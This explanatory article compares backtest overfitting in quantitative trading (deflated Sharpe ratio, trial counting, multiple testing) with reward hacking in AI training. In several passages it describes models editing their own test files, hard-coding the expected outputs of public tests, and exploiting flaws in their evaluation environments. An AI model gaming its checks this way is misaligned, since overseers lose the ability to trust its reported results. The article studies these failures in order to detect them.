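# Backtest overfitting in quantitative trading, and which of its safeguards help detect reward hacking in AI training

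## How a winning backtest and a high training reward can both mislead

Quantitative finance uses explicit rules and statistical models to trade. Backtest overfitting happens when a researcher tries many trading strategies on the same historical data and keeps the one with the best record. If the researcher tries enough strategies, that record may be due more to chance than to any pattern in the market, and the strategy then performs worse than its record when someone trades it. Reward hacking happens when an AI model in training learns to raise its score in ways that do not achieve the intended task, or that undermine it.

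Traders and AI developers both optimize a proxy, a score they can compute today, because they cannot directly observe the target, which is future profit or properly done work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats overfitting as a special case of the broader problem with proxies, in which the proxy is a score on a finite sample. People in finance have worked for decades on ways to tell whether a high score is real. Whether those methods also work in AI training depends on why the score was too high.

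### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on historical data. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a popular example, a rule that holds a stock whenever its average price over the last *m* days is above its average over a longer stretch of *n* days. The researcher runs this rule over some years of prices, records each day's profit or loss, then changes *m* and *n* and runs it again. Each run is a trial. Data used to choose *m* and *n* are in-sample, and all other data are out-of-sample. A holdout is a stretch of data that the researcher sets aside to test the choice afterward.

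The usual score is the Sharpe ratio: the strategy's mean return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what a government note pays) divided by the standard deviation of those returns. With mean excess return μ, standard deviation σ and *q* returns a year, the annualized ratio is

$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}$$

Suppose a strategy beats the risk-free rate by 1% in an average month, with a standard deviation of 4%. Its monthly ratio is 0.25, and multiplying by √12 gives about 0.87 a year. (The square-root scaling assumes that returns in different months are independent.)

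A backtest's Sharpe ratio is a rough estimate from a sample. Bailey and colleagues explain that the variance of an annualized Sharpe ratio (SR) is approximately (1 + SR²/(2*q*))/*y*, where *y* is the number of years of data and *q* is the number of returns per year. With five years of monthly returns, a ratio of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.45, so the 95% range runs from just below zero to nearly 1.8. Five years of data may therefore be too little to distinguish a respectable strategy from a worthless one.

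Trading firms give backtest results a lot of weight, but they also use other checks. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) reported that Man Numeric, the quantitative equity unit of the hedge fund Man Group, has an AI system that generates, codes and backtests trading ideas. In AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*, the portfolio manager Ziang Fang describes how the firm vets an idea. The researcher, human or machine, states a hypothesis with an economic rationale and may not reverse it after seeing the backtest. An idea that meets the investment committee's thresholds goes into live trading, where the firm compares its results with the research and with the decline in performance it expected. Hedgeweek's *Man group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reported that several dozen of the system's signals had been approved for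 live trading. According to AI Street, Man Group warns that more testing raises the odds of finding bogus signals.

Many practitioners halve a reported backtest Sharpe ratio, a habit that Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, attribute to worries about data mining. The rule is crude because it applies the same discount to a strategy that was someone's first idea as to the best of ten thousand strategies tried.

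### Training on a reward

A language model in training is a policy, meaning that it assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

One is a reward model, which engineers fit to human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard method. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each response a number *r*, and engineers fit it so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

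$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A gap of zero means A and B are equally likely to be chosen, and a gap of one means A should be chosen about 73% of the time. Training then raises the policy's average *r*, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Liu and colleagues note that without this penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

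The other source is a verifier, an automated check such as a set of unit tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts a response and 0 if it rejects it, so training maximizes the probability of acceptance. Code that passes the tests but fails on inputs the tests omit is an accepted error, and it receives the same reward as correct code.

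*Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a simple case of reward hacking. A model is rewarded when the program it writes to solve an arithmetic problem passes a test file, but the model can also change that file. The researchers therefore run each program against a separate "gold" test too, and they define reward hacking as the gap between the two rewards. Reward hacking can also be subtler. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, points out that some official test suites are public, so a coding agent could write the expected outputs straight into its program.

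Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{proxy}(\pi') > J_{proxy}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi') < J_{true}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

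That second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomize. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, its expected reward is 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

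Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable, which makes the definition a poor guide to how much harm to expect. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes a threshold instead. Under that threshold, as formally stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable when the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues optimized random proxies in small artificial environments such as grids and trees, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure is not an estimate for language models, but it shows that optimizing a hackable proxy often doesn't lead to hacking.

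### What goes into a score

A backtest result and a training reward both break down in the same way:

**observed score = true value + sampling noise + systematic error**

The true value is what the strategy would earn on average, or how well the model really does the task, under the conditions of the test. Sampling noise comes from which months or test problems happened to be sampled. It shrinks as the sample grows and changes with each new sample. Systematic error is the gap between the measure and what it is meant to measure that remains however much data is used. Picking the highest score favours all three terms, so the winner is likely to be better than average, luckier than average, and helped by any flaws in the measure.

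The part of a winner's score that comes from luck is called selection luck. Bailey and colleagues calculated that if someone tries ten strategies with no skill on one year of data, the best one has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) gives an extreme example, a strategy that buys and sells short New York stocks according to the third letter of their ticker symbols. It earned nearly 6% a year beyond what known risks would explain, and its results were stronger from 1989 to 2015 than from 1963 to 1988, the period supposedly used to choose it. With thousands of letter combinations to search, some will do well in both periods by chance.

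Selection luck affects AI developers whenever they choose among models using a small test. Suppose a team has twenty versions of a model, each of which can solve half of all problems of some type, and scores each on its own random draw of 100 problems. The standard error of each score is five percentage points, so the best of the twenty will score about 59% on average. On new problems, that version will average 50%. Gencay (2026) makes the same point in *What survives honest evaluation?* about any AI agent that searches through solutions and reports its own best result.

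More data does not remove systematic error. A backtest that omits trading costs overstates profits, and adding another twenty years of prices would not correct this. The omission also biases the search toward strategies that trade often, because they benefit most from it. The AI counterpart is a test suite that accepts a patch that does not fix the bug, however many times the suite is run. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) notes that the policy is then rewarded for the wrong behavior.

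Reward hacking can happen without luck. Moya and colleagues analyse an idealized form of training without sampling noise, and they still find conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. Suppose the verifier at first accepts 50% of a model's responses, and a tenth of those are wrong. Later it accepts 70%, and four tenths of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 20 percentage points, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 45% to 42%.

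The line between noise and systematic error is not always clear. If an agent writes the expected outputs of public tests into its program, rerunning those tests will never reveal the error. New tests of the same kind would, much as out-of-sample data expose an overfitted strategy. *Multi-step SWE* grades some tasks on modified tests for this reason. But an agent that can overwrite the tests would pass the new ones too.

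A fourth possible cause of failure is that the score was accurate but conditions changed after the test. The equation doesn't cover this because it describes only conditions at the time of the test. In the summer of 2025, long-short equity funds (which buy some shares and bet against others) lost an estimated 4% in under two months while broad markets rose 8%. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* attributes this to crowding, meaning that too many funds held the same positions. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since two bad months could also be bad luck.

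Liu and colleagues give a good example of the AI case, though they use it to illustrate something else. Two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers Jacob Zuma, the other answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and the human judge prefers the second answer. Before February 2018, the first answer was right. A reward model fitted to judgments from 2017 would have correctly rewarded it, and a policy trained on that reward would have been wrong a year later, even though the original score had no flaw.

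These causes are hard to tell apart from results alone. Arnott and colleagues cite eight popular stock-picking factors that earned an average of 5.8% a year before publication and 2.4% after. Other investors may have read the papers and traded the profits away, the factors may have been selected partly for lucky results that did not repeat, or both.

### The four Goodhart effects

AI researchers usually discuss such failures under the name of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure, which overlap with the causes above but do not match them one to one.

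*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the formula. If the true value X and the noise Z are independent and normal, both with mean zero, then

$$E[X \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{Var(X)}{Var(X)+Var(Z)}$$

Suppose true Sharpe ratios across a pool of strategies have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a one-year backtest adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A strategy that scores 2.0 then has an expected true ratio of 0.4, and the difference is selection luck. Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a higher expected true ratio, but the increase is smaller than it seems. This kind of noise cannot produce the pattern in the paper's experiments, where the true score, supplied by a second "gold" reward model, rose and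 then fell as optimization went on.

Regressional Goodhart does not match sampling noise exactly, because it also includes errors that a fresh sample would not remove. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is an imperfect guide to ability, but measuring the players again would not help, because the gap between height and ability is fixed for each player. That makes it a systematic error by the definitions used above. Whether a fresh sample would remove an error is the distinction that matters most when choosing a safeguard.

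In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A reward model trained only on examples in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This systematic error barely shows until someone optimizes for the proxy. One subtype is called "change in regime", by which Manheim and Garrabrant mean a regime that selection reaches, as when wind speeds exceed what the instruments can measure. This differs from a market changing after a backtest, because no time needs to pass.

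*Causal* Goodhart arises when acting on the system changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. A builder who puts many windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind. Crowded trades fit this category well, since the funds' own buying moves the prices their backtests relied on. A new president of South Africa fits none of the Goodhart categories, because no optimizer caused the change. Causal Goodhart also includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which means setting the measure directly, as a teacher does by altering grades or a model does by rewriting its test file.

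*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with goals of its own. The usual example, perhaps a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Reward hacking is closely similar, because the trainer offers an incentive and the policy finds an unplanned way to earn it. This can happen without any intent on the policy's part, since training reinforces whatever the verifier rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged its models too weak for adversarial strategies, but that no longer holds for the strongest systems. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites reports of frontier models exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities in their own evaluation environments.

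"Adversarial" describes who causes an error, though, not what kind of error it is. A fund manager who shows a client the best of 500 backtests without mentioning the other 499 is exploiting sampling noise, while a model that edits its tests is exploiting a flaw in the measure. These errors are both adversarial but need different remedies.

Finance researchers designed each of their safeguards to address a particular cause of misleading results. The deflated Sharpe ratio, for instance, tests whether a winner's score exceeds what luck alone would produce in that many trials. It does not detect a broken simulator. When Gencay planted a strategy that could see future prices, the strategy passed every statistical test. Verifiers present a similar difficulty, since Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to identify which accepted responses are errors. Whether a safeguard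 helps in a given case of AI training therefore depends on whether it addresses the cause at work there. A team that picks the best of fifty saved versions of a model on a small test set faces the same selection problem as a trader and can use the same correction. That correction will not help if the model has learned to edit the test file.

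## Counting the trials and deflating the winner's score

To correct a winning backtest for selection luck, researchers need to estimate the Sharpe ratio that the best of their strategies would have reached if none had any skill. They can do this from just the number of trials they ran and the spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) builds what is now the standard test on that estimate.

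### The best of N strategies without skill

Suppose N strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Their backtested ratios still differ because of sampling noise. If the noise is roughly normal, each ratio is √V times a standard normal draw, where V is the variance of the ratios across trials. (On *y* years of data, noise alone makes V about 1/*y*.) To find the expected highest ratio, we still need K(N), the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

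The inverse normal, Z(p), is the level that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. A single draw exceeds Z(1 − 1/N) with probability 1/N, so on average one of N draws exceeds it. For 100 draws, that level is Z(0.99), or 2.33, which is a reasonable first guess at the maximum.

The guess is somewhat low. All N draws fall below it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 1/e, or 37%, so the maximum is usually higher. A single draw exceeds the higher level Z(1 − 1/(Ne)) with probability 1/(Ne), so all N draws fall below it with probability about e^(−1/e), or 69%.

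These two probabilities are the values at x = 0 and x = 1 of the function exp(−e^(−x)). That function is the Gumbel distribution, which the maximum of many normal draws approaches after suitable rescaling. The two levels supply the scale, with the lower one as zero and the gap between them as one unit. The mean of the Gumbel distribution is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, g ≈ 0.5772, so the expected maximum is the lower level plus 0.5772 of the gap:

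$$K(N) = (1-g)\,Z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + g\,Z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

The best Sharpe ratio to expect from luck alone is then

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,K(N)$$

For 100 trials, K is 0.4228 × 2.326 + 0.5772 × 2.680 = 2.53. For ten trials it is 1.57, the figure Bailey and colleagues gave for ten worthless strategies on one year of data, where V is 1. The formula is an approximation for large N, but at ten trials it is already close to the exact value of 1.54. K grows slowly, to 3.26 for a thousand trials and 3.86 for ten thousand. The derivation isn't specific to finance, so it is also relevant to best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a scorer picks one.

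### How many trials a backtest can support

More data lowers the threshold, because the noise in each ratio shrinks with the square root of the number of years. With *y* years, the best of N worthless strategies should reach about K(N)/√*y*. Bailey and colleagues set this equal to some level E and solved for *y*, which gives the minimum backtest length in years:

$$MinBTL \approx \left(\frac{K(N)}{E}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{E^2}$$

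The paper's example sets E = 1. K(45) is 2.236 and its square is 5.0, so five years of data allow at most 45 independent trials. With more trials, the best of the worthless strategies is expected to have a backtested Sharpe ratio above 1. The simpler bound on the right is much stricter, since 2 ln N reaches 5 at only 12 trials.

At the limit of 45 independent trials, the chance that at least one worthless strategy reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 44%, so such a result would not be surprising. It takes about 235 trials to raise that chance to 95%. Bailey and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a researcher who exceeds the limit is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1.

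### From a threshold to a probability

A winner can also beat the luck threshold by luck. If the threshold is 1.27 and the winner scored 1.5, whether the margin means anything depends on how precisely the backtest measured that 1.5. The probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced for judging a track record, handles this. If S is the observed Sharpe ratio and B is any benchmark, then

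$$PSR(B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(S-B)\sqrt{T-1}}{D}\right), \qquad D^2 = 1-\gamma_3 S+\tfrac{1}{4}(\gamma_4-1)S^2$$

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and T is the number of returns. S and B are per return, so with daily data one first divides an annual ratio by √252. The fraction is the margin over the benchmark in standard errors.

The denominator adjusts for the shape of the returns. γ₃ is their skewness, which is negative when occasional large losses interrupt many small gains. γ₄ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common. For a strategy with a positive Sharpe ratio, negative skewness and high kurtosis both enlarge the denominator and pull the result toward one half, because such returns make the estimated Sharpe ratio less reliable. For example, a fund that sells insurance against market crashes has a smooth record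 until the first crash, so a sample without a crash overstates its mean return and understates its risk.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the same formula with the luck threshold as the benchmark, DSR = PSR(SR₀). A common pass mark is 0.95.

The result is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would have scored lower than this one did. People usually read it as the probability that the strategy's true ratio exceeds the threshold. The two probabilities can differ a great deal if good strategies are rare. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among five common errors in using the ratio.

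### A worked case

A researcher tests 100 strategies on five years of daily data, or 1,260 returns. The best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, and the ratios of all 100 have a standard deviation of 0.5. The returns are normally distributed.

1. The luck threshold is 0.5 × 2.53 = 1.27 a year.
2. Dividing by √252 = 15.87 gives daily figures of 0.0945 for the winner and 0.0797 for the threshold.
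3. With skewness 0 and kurtosis 3, the denominator is √(1 + 0.0945²/2) = 1.002.
4. If this had been the only trial, the benchmark would be zero, and the fraction would be 0.0945 × √1259 / 1.002 = 3.35. Φ(3.35) is above 0.999.
5. After deflation the fraction is (0.0945 − 0.0797) × √1259 / 1.002 = 0.52, and Φ(0.52) is 0.70.

The same backtest is therefore nearly conclusive if it was the researcher's only idea, but weak evidence if it was the best of a hundred. The table below keeps the winner and the spread fixed and varies only the number of trials. The last column gives the minimum backtest length for E = 1.

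| Trials | K(N) | Luck threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Minimum backtest length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 0.70 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 | 0.39 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.93 | 0.17 | 14.9 |

The threshold also depends on the standard deviation of the ratios, which is 0.5 here. On five years of data, sampling noise alone would give the ratios a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45. The rest of the spread may reflect real differences between the strategies, but the threshold is calculated as if all of it were luck. Using 0.45 instead of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1.13 and raises the deflated ratio to 0.79.

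The original method uses the variance of the recorded trials. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) uses the theoretical sampling variance instead. One advantage is that a few terrible strategies in the pool cannot inflate the theoretical variance.

### What counts as a trial

Every backtest that could have produced the winner counts as a trial, including those the researcher abandoned. Changing the stop-loss (the loss at which a strategy exits) or the holding period creates a new trial, even if the idea behind the strategy stays the same. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) presents an online tool that shows how fast such changes add up. The tool varies only the day of the month a strategy enters the market, its holding period, its stop-loss, and whether it bets on a rise or a fall, but the preset limits allow about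 20,000 combinations. In one example on random prices, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 in-sample and −0.18 out-of-sample.

Few researchers could reconstruct such a count from memory, so having software keep it is safer. In Gencay's system, a language model assembles strategies from a fixed set of tools, and every candidate goes through a single entry point that backtests it and records the result. Proposals that fail validation are not backtested and don't count. Gencay deliberately left one backtest out of the log, that of the planted strategy, which had access to future prices and a Sharpe ratio of 35. Adding it to the hundred trials of the worked case would raise the luck threshold from 1.27 to about 8.9, which no legitimate strategy could pass.

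*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a sequel by the same researcher, recomputes the threshold after every trial. The count includes the strategy the search started from and any earlier trials it inherited, so a budget of 100 new candidates typically ends with 102 to 104 entries. Inherited trials with no recorded Sharpe ratio add to N but not to V. A separate program recalculates every threshold and decision from the log and requires an exact match. This catches errors and tampering in the accounting, but it cannot detect a backtest that someone ran elsewhere.

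Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested whether language models that read company news can predict share prices. They kept an append-only log, from which entries cannot be deleted, and deflated their results for 545 trials. The test period had only about 140 trading days, so the luck threshold came to 0.26 a day, or roughly 4.1 a year. No pre-registered strategy survived trading costs and deflation. With a threshold that high, almost any real strategy would have failed too, because seven months is too short a test for so many trials.

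Even a perfect log of a researcher's trials gives only a lower bound on the number behind a result. Testing a rule from a published paper adds however many trials its inventors ran, and using a language model trained on the trading literature adds many more. If those earlier tests used overlapping data, they were part of the selection process, but the log doesn't count them.

### Trials that resemble one another

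The formula for K(N) treats the trials as independent, and they rarely are. A moving-average rule with windows of 20 and 100 days makes nearly the same trades as one with windows of 21 and 100. Researchers therefore often replace N with an effective number of trials. One version, the Kish size, uses the average correlation ρ between the trials' returns:

$$N_{eff} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

By the Kish formula, 100 trials with an average correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent trials. Another estimate uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how many independent patterns account for most of the variation. For searches of about a hundred trials each, Gençay got 10 to 32 by the Kish formula and 6 to 8 from the eigenvalues. Santoni and colleagues also use eigenvalues, but apply them to the strategies' parameter settings. Their method needs no return histories,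 but two quite different settings can produce the same trades.

The number of trials counted can determine whether a strategy passes the usual test. In the worked case, counting seven trials instead of 100 raises the deflated Sharpe ratio from 0.70 to 0.96, which is enough to pass.

Whether to replace N with the effective number of trials depends on how the trials are correlated. Suppose all 100 hold mostly the same stocks, so their returns share a common component. A good year for those stocks raises all their Sharpe ratios together without widening the spread between them, so the measured V is already smaller. N should then stay at 100, because reducing it too would correct for the same correlation twice. If the trials instead form seven families of near-copies, N should be close to seven. A researcher who uses the theoretical sampling variance for V has not accounted for any correlation,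 and so needs the effective number.

A search over a single pair of stocks shows how much a shared component can matter. Graziano (2026) tested 901 versions of a strategy that bets on the price gap between PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares returning to normal, in *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*. The versions differed only in how unusual the gap had to be to open a trade and how close to normal it had to be to close one. With the market turmoil of early 2020 excluded, the winner had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated ratio of 0.423.

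Those figures imply a luck threshold of around 0.37, and so a spread of only about 0.11 across the trials. That is a quarter of the sampling error of a single strategy over five years, so picking the best of 901 added little luck. The record was unconvincing anyway, because a ratio of 0.28 over that period has a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of only about 0.73 even as a single trial. From 2023 on, the strategy made one trade and lost $28,131 from a starting balance of $100,000. Graziano tentatively suggests that the two share prices had stopped moving together, which no correction for the number of trials could have predicted.

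Gençay's search uses the full count of trials to decide whether to accept a strategy, because a search could shrink an effective number by submitting near-copies. Gençay reports the effective number afterward to show how strict the threshold was. Using the effective number instead would have lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36.

### When the trial history is missing

The most common practical obstacle is that outsiders don't know N. Bailey and colleagues observe that academic articles and investment proposals almost never disclose it. A reader can still calculate how many trials would make the result unconvincing. In the worked case, the deflated ratio is just above 0.95 with nine trials and below it with ten, so anyone who doubts that the researcher stopped at nine can set the result aside without knowing the real number. The calculation still requires a value for V, and the theoretical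 sampling variance is a reasonable starting point.

Researchers can also lose access to their own trials. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, deflates the score of a rule for selling stocks and estimates V from seven variants of that rule. Those seven were the only trials the researchers could rerun, although they had also varied how the strategy bought stocks. A standard deviation estimated from seven values has a standard error of nearly 30%. In the worked case, an error of that size would put the deflated ratio anywhere from 0.38 to 0.91.

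*QuantCortex* (2026), which audits backtests of machine-learning strategies, is more cautious. When the trial history is incomplete, it reports ordinary performance figures and intervals and states that they are conditional on the strategies in the study. This is probably better when the missing trials outnumber the recorded ones, because readers will assume a deflated ratio is fully corrected even if it was calculated from a partial count.

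### Returns that are not normal

Many strategies have skewed returns with fat tails, but this usually matters less than the number of trials. If the winner in the worked case had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, a severe departure from normality, its deflated ratio would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68. The effect is larger for strategies with higher Sharpe ratios. A programming walkthrough, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), applies the same skewness and kurtosis to a winner with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, using 100 trials, a variance of 0.5 across trials and 1,250 days of data. The deflated ratio is about 0.90, compared with 0.94 for normal returns.

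The formula treats each day's return as independent of the last, but turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, and gains or losses can run in streaks. Santoni and colleagues leave the deflated ratio unchanged and report a separate correction for this dependence. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of an estimated Sharpe ratio when volatility clusters, which a researcher could use in the formula's denominator instead.

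### Real strategies that the test rejects

Deflation makes false discoveries rarer, but it also misses many real ones. To reach 0.95 in the worked case, a winner would need a measured Sharpe ratio of about 2.0. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.0, which most investors would be glad to own, has about a 1% chance of scoring that high in five years. With a true ratio of 1.5, the chance is still about 13%.

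The remedy is more data, and a great deal of it. For a single trial, inverting the probabilistic Sharpe ratio gives the minimum track record length, the number of returns needed to show at confidence 1 − α that the true ratio is above zero:

$$MinTRL = 1+\left(\frac{D\,Z(1-\alpha)}{S}\right)^2$$

S is again the observed ratio per return, and D is the denominator of the probabilistic Sharpe ratio.

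If daily returns are normal, it takes about 2.7 years of data to show with 95% confidence that a strategy with an observed annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 has a true ratio above zero. If that strategy was the best of 100 independent trials, it takes about 17 years, even if the trials' ratios differ only because of noise. Gencay similarly concludes that confirming a moderate edge in a slow-trading strategy takes decades of out-of-sample data or a large number of separate bets.

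It is hard to tell from real markets how often the test is wrong. Gençay had 37 searches by language models accept a strategy only if it beat the luck threshold, and 36 of them accepted nothing. Some rejected strategies later had Sharpe ratios of up to 0.77. But the confidence interval of every strategy the searches selected included zero, even that of the one accepted, which later had a ratio of 0.58. The searches of US shares had four years of later data, which is enough to measure a Sharpe ratio only to within about ±1, so the data could neither confirm nor refute most of the rejections.

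Simulated markets are more informative, because the researcher knows which strategies have a real edge. Santoni and colleagues found that the deflated ratio ranked a strategy with an edge above one without in 98.8% of pairs at their main difficulty setting. Adding four further checks to form a composite score raised this only to 98.9%. On real data, the composite score was essentially uncorrelated with later performance (rank correlation 0.013). The researchers attribute this to a pool in which few strategies had any edge left.

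Santoni and colleagues also found that, among 359,062 backtests on their commercial platform, between 60% and 95% of deflated ratios came out as exactly zero, depending on the type of strategy. Strategies that score zero cannot be ranked against each other, even if some came much closer to the threshold than others. The team therefore ranks strategies by the fraction inside Φ, which preserves how far each one is from the threshold.

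### Estimating what the winner is worth

An investor deciding how much money to commit needs an estimate of the winner's true Sharpe ratio, which a pass mark does not provide. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) compares nine estimators. The simplest uses the winner's score unadjusted. Another uses the average score of all the trials. A third subtracts the expected maximum of the noise, K(N)/√*y*, from the winner's score.

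Pav recommends the James–Stein estimator, which statisticians developed for estimating many noisy quantities at once. It moves the winner's score toward the average of all the trials. If *m* is that average and the trials use *y* years of data, then in annual terms

$$\widehat{SR}_{JS} = m + s\,(\widehat{SR}_{max}-m), \qquad s = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{(N-2)/y}{(N-1)V}\right)$$

The factor *s* is roughly the share of the spread across trials that noise cannot explain. If the strategies differ no more than noise would predict, *s* is near zero and the winner's adjusted score is close to the pool's average. The formula for regressional Goodhart uses the same idea, with the true variance estimated here from the trials.

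In the worked case, *s* is 1 − (98 × 0.2)/(99 × 0.25), or 0.21. If the hundred strategies average zero, the James–Stein estimate for the winner is 0.31. Subtracting the expected maximum gives 0.37. Halving the score, as is customary, would give 0.75, more than twice either estimate. If the strategies had averaged 0.3, the James–Stein estimate would be 0.55, because a winner from a better pool is more likely to be good.

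Pav tested the estimators on simulated strategies, varying the number of trials, the length of the data, and the size and shape of the differences in skill. In one test, several simulated research teams each submitted their best strategy. Pav used Kendall's correlation to measure how well each estimator ranked these winners, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Across 60,000 simulations with independent returns, James–Stein scored 0.57, subtracting the expected maximum scored 0.45, and the raw Sharpe ratio scored 0.15. An investor who compares teams by their best backtests therefore learns very little unless the teams also disclose how many strategies they tried and how those strategies scored.

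Two of the other methods, which use the gap between the top two scores, did poorly. They produce extreme estimates when those scores nearly tie. GMLEB, another method, was usually second to James–Stein, but Pav would prefer GMLEB if there were reason to think only a few of the strategies were good. Pav warns that the simulations cover a limited set of conditions, which may not represent real searches.

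Correlation between the strategies weakens the case for James–Stein. When correlations ranged from 0 to 0.9, its overall score fell to 0.34, barely ahead of several rivals. Where the correlation was above 0.75, the raw Sharpe ratio did best, at 0.32 against 0.22. When all the strategies share nearly the same noise, the winner was hardly luckier than the others, so there is little selection luck to remove. They may still all have been lucky together, and only a longer record would show that.

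## Setting the bar when many strategies are tested at once

The deflated Sharpe ratio evaluates a single strategy, the best one found in a search. But a fund that has tested 300 ideas may want to keep twenty of them, and someone reading 300 published results in a field wants to know how many to believe. Both need a bar for all the results at once, and how high it should be depends on which mistakes do the most harm.

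Researchers usually set the bar as a t-statistic, which is a strategy's average return divided by the standard error of that average. It equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a ratio of 0.5 over 16 years gives a t-statistic of 2. The p-value is the probability that a strategy with a true average return of zero would produce a t-statistic at least that far from zero. By convention, a t-statistic of about 2, or a p-value of 5%, counts as a discovery. That convention suits a single test, but if researchers test 300 worthless strategies, about 15 will pass by chance.

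### Two ways to count errors

A tester can control the *family-wise error rate*, which is the probability of making even one false discovery, or the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. If F of R discoveries are false, then

$$FWER = P(F \ge 1), \qquad FDR = E\!\left[\frac{F}{R}\right]$$

where F/R is zero if nothing passes. The false discovery rate is never the higher of the two. They are equal when every strategy is worthless, because any discovery is then false. They differ most when many strategies are good. Five duds among 100 discoveries are a false share of only 5%, but a family-wise failure all the same.

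An investor putting everything into one strategy should control the family-wise error rate, but one who spreads money over fifty strategies can tolerate a few that don't work, and will find more good ones by controlling the false discovery rate.

Neither rate measures how many good strategies a tester throws away. Harvey, Liu and Zhu, in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016), illustrate this with an invented field that tests 700 ideas. It publishes 100, of which 50 are false, and abandons 600, of which 100 are real. A higher bar would remove some of the 50 false discoveries, but the field would also abandon more real ideas.

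### Three corrections applied to one list

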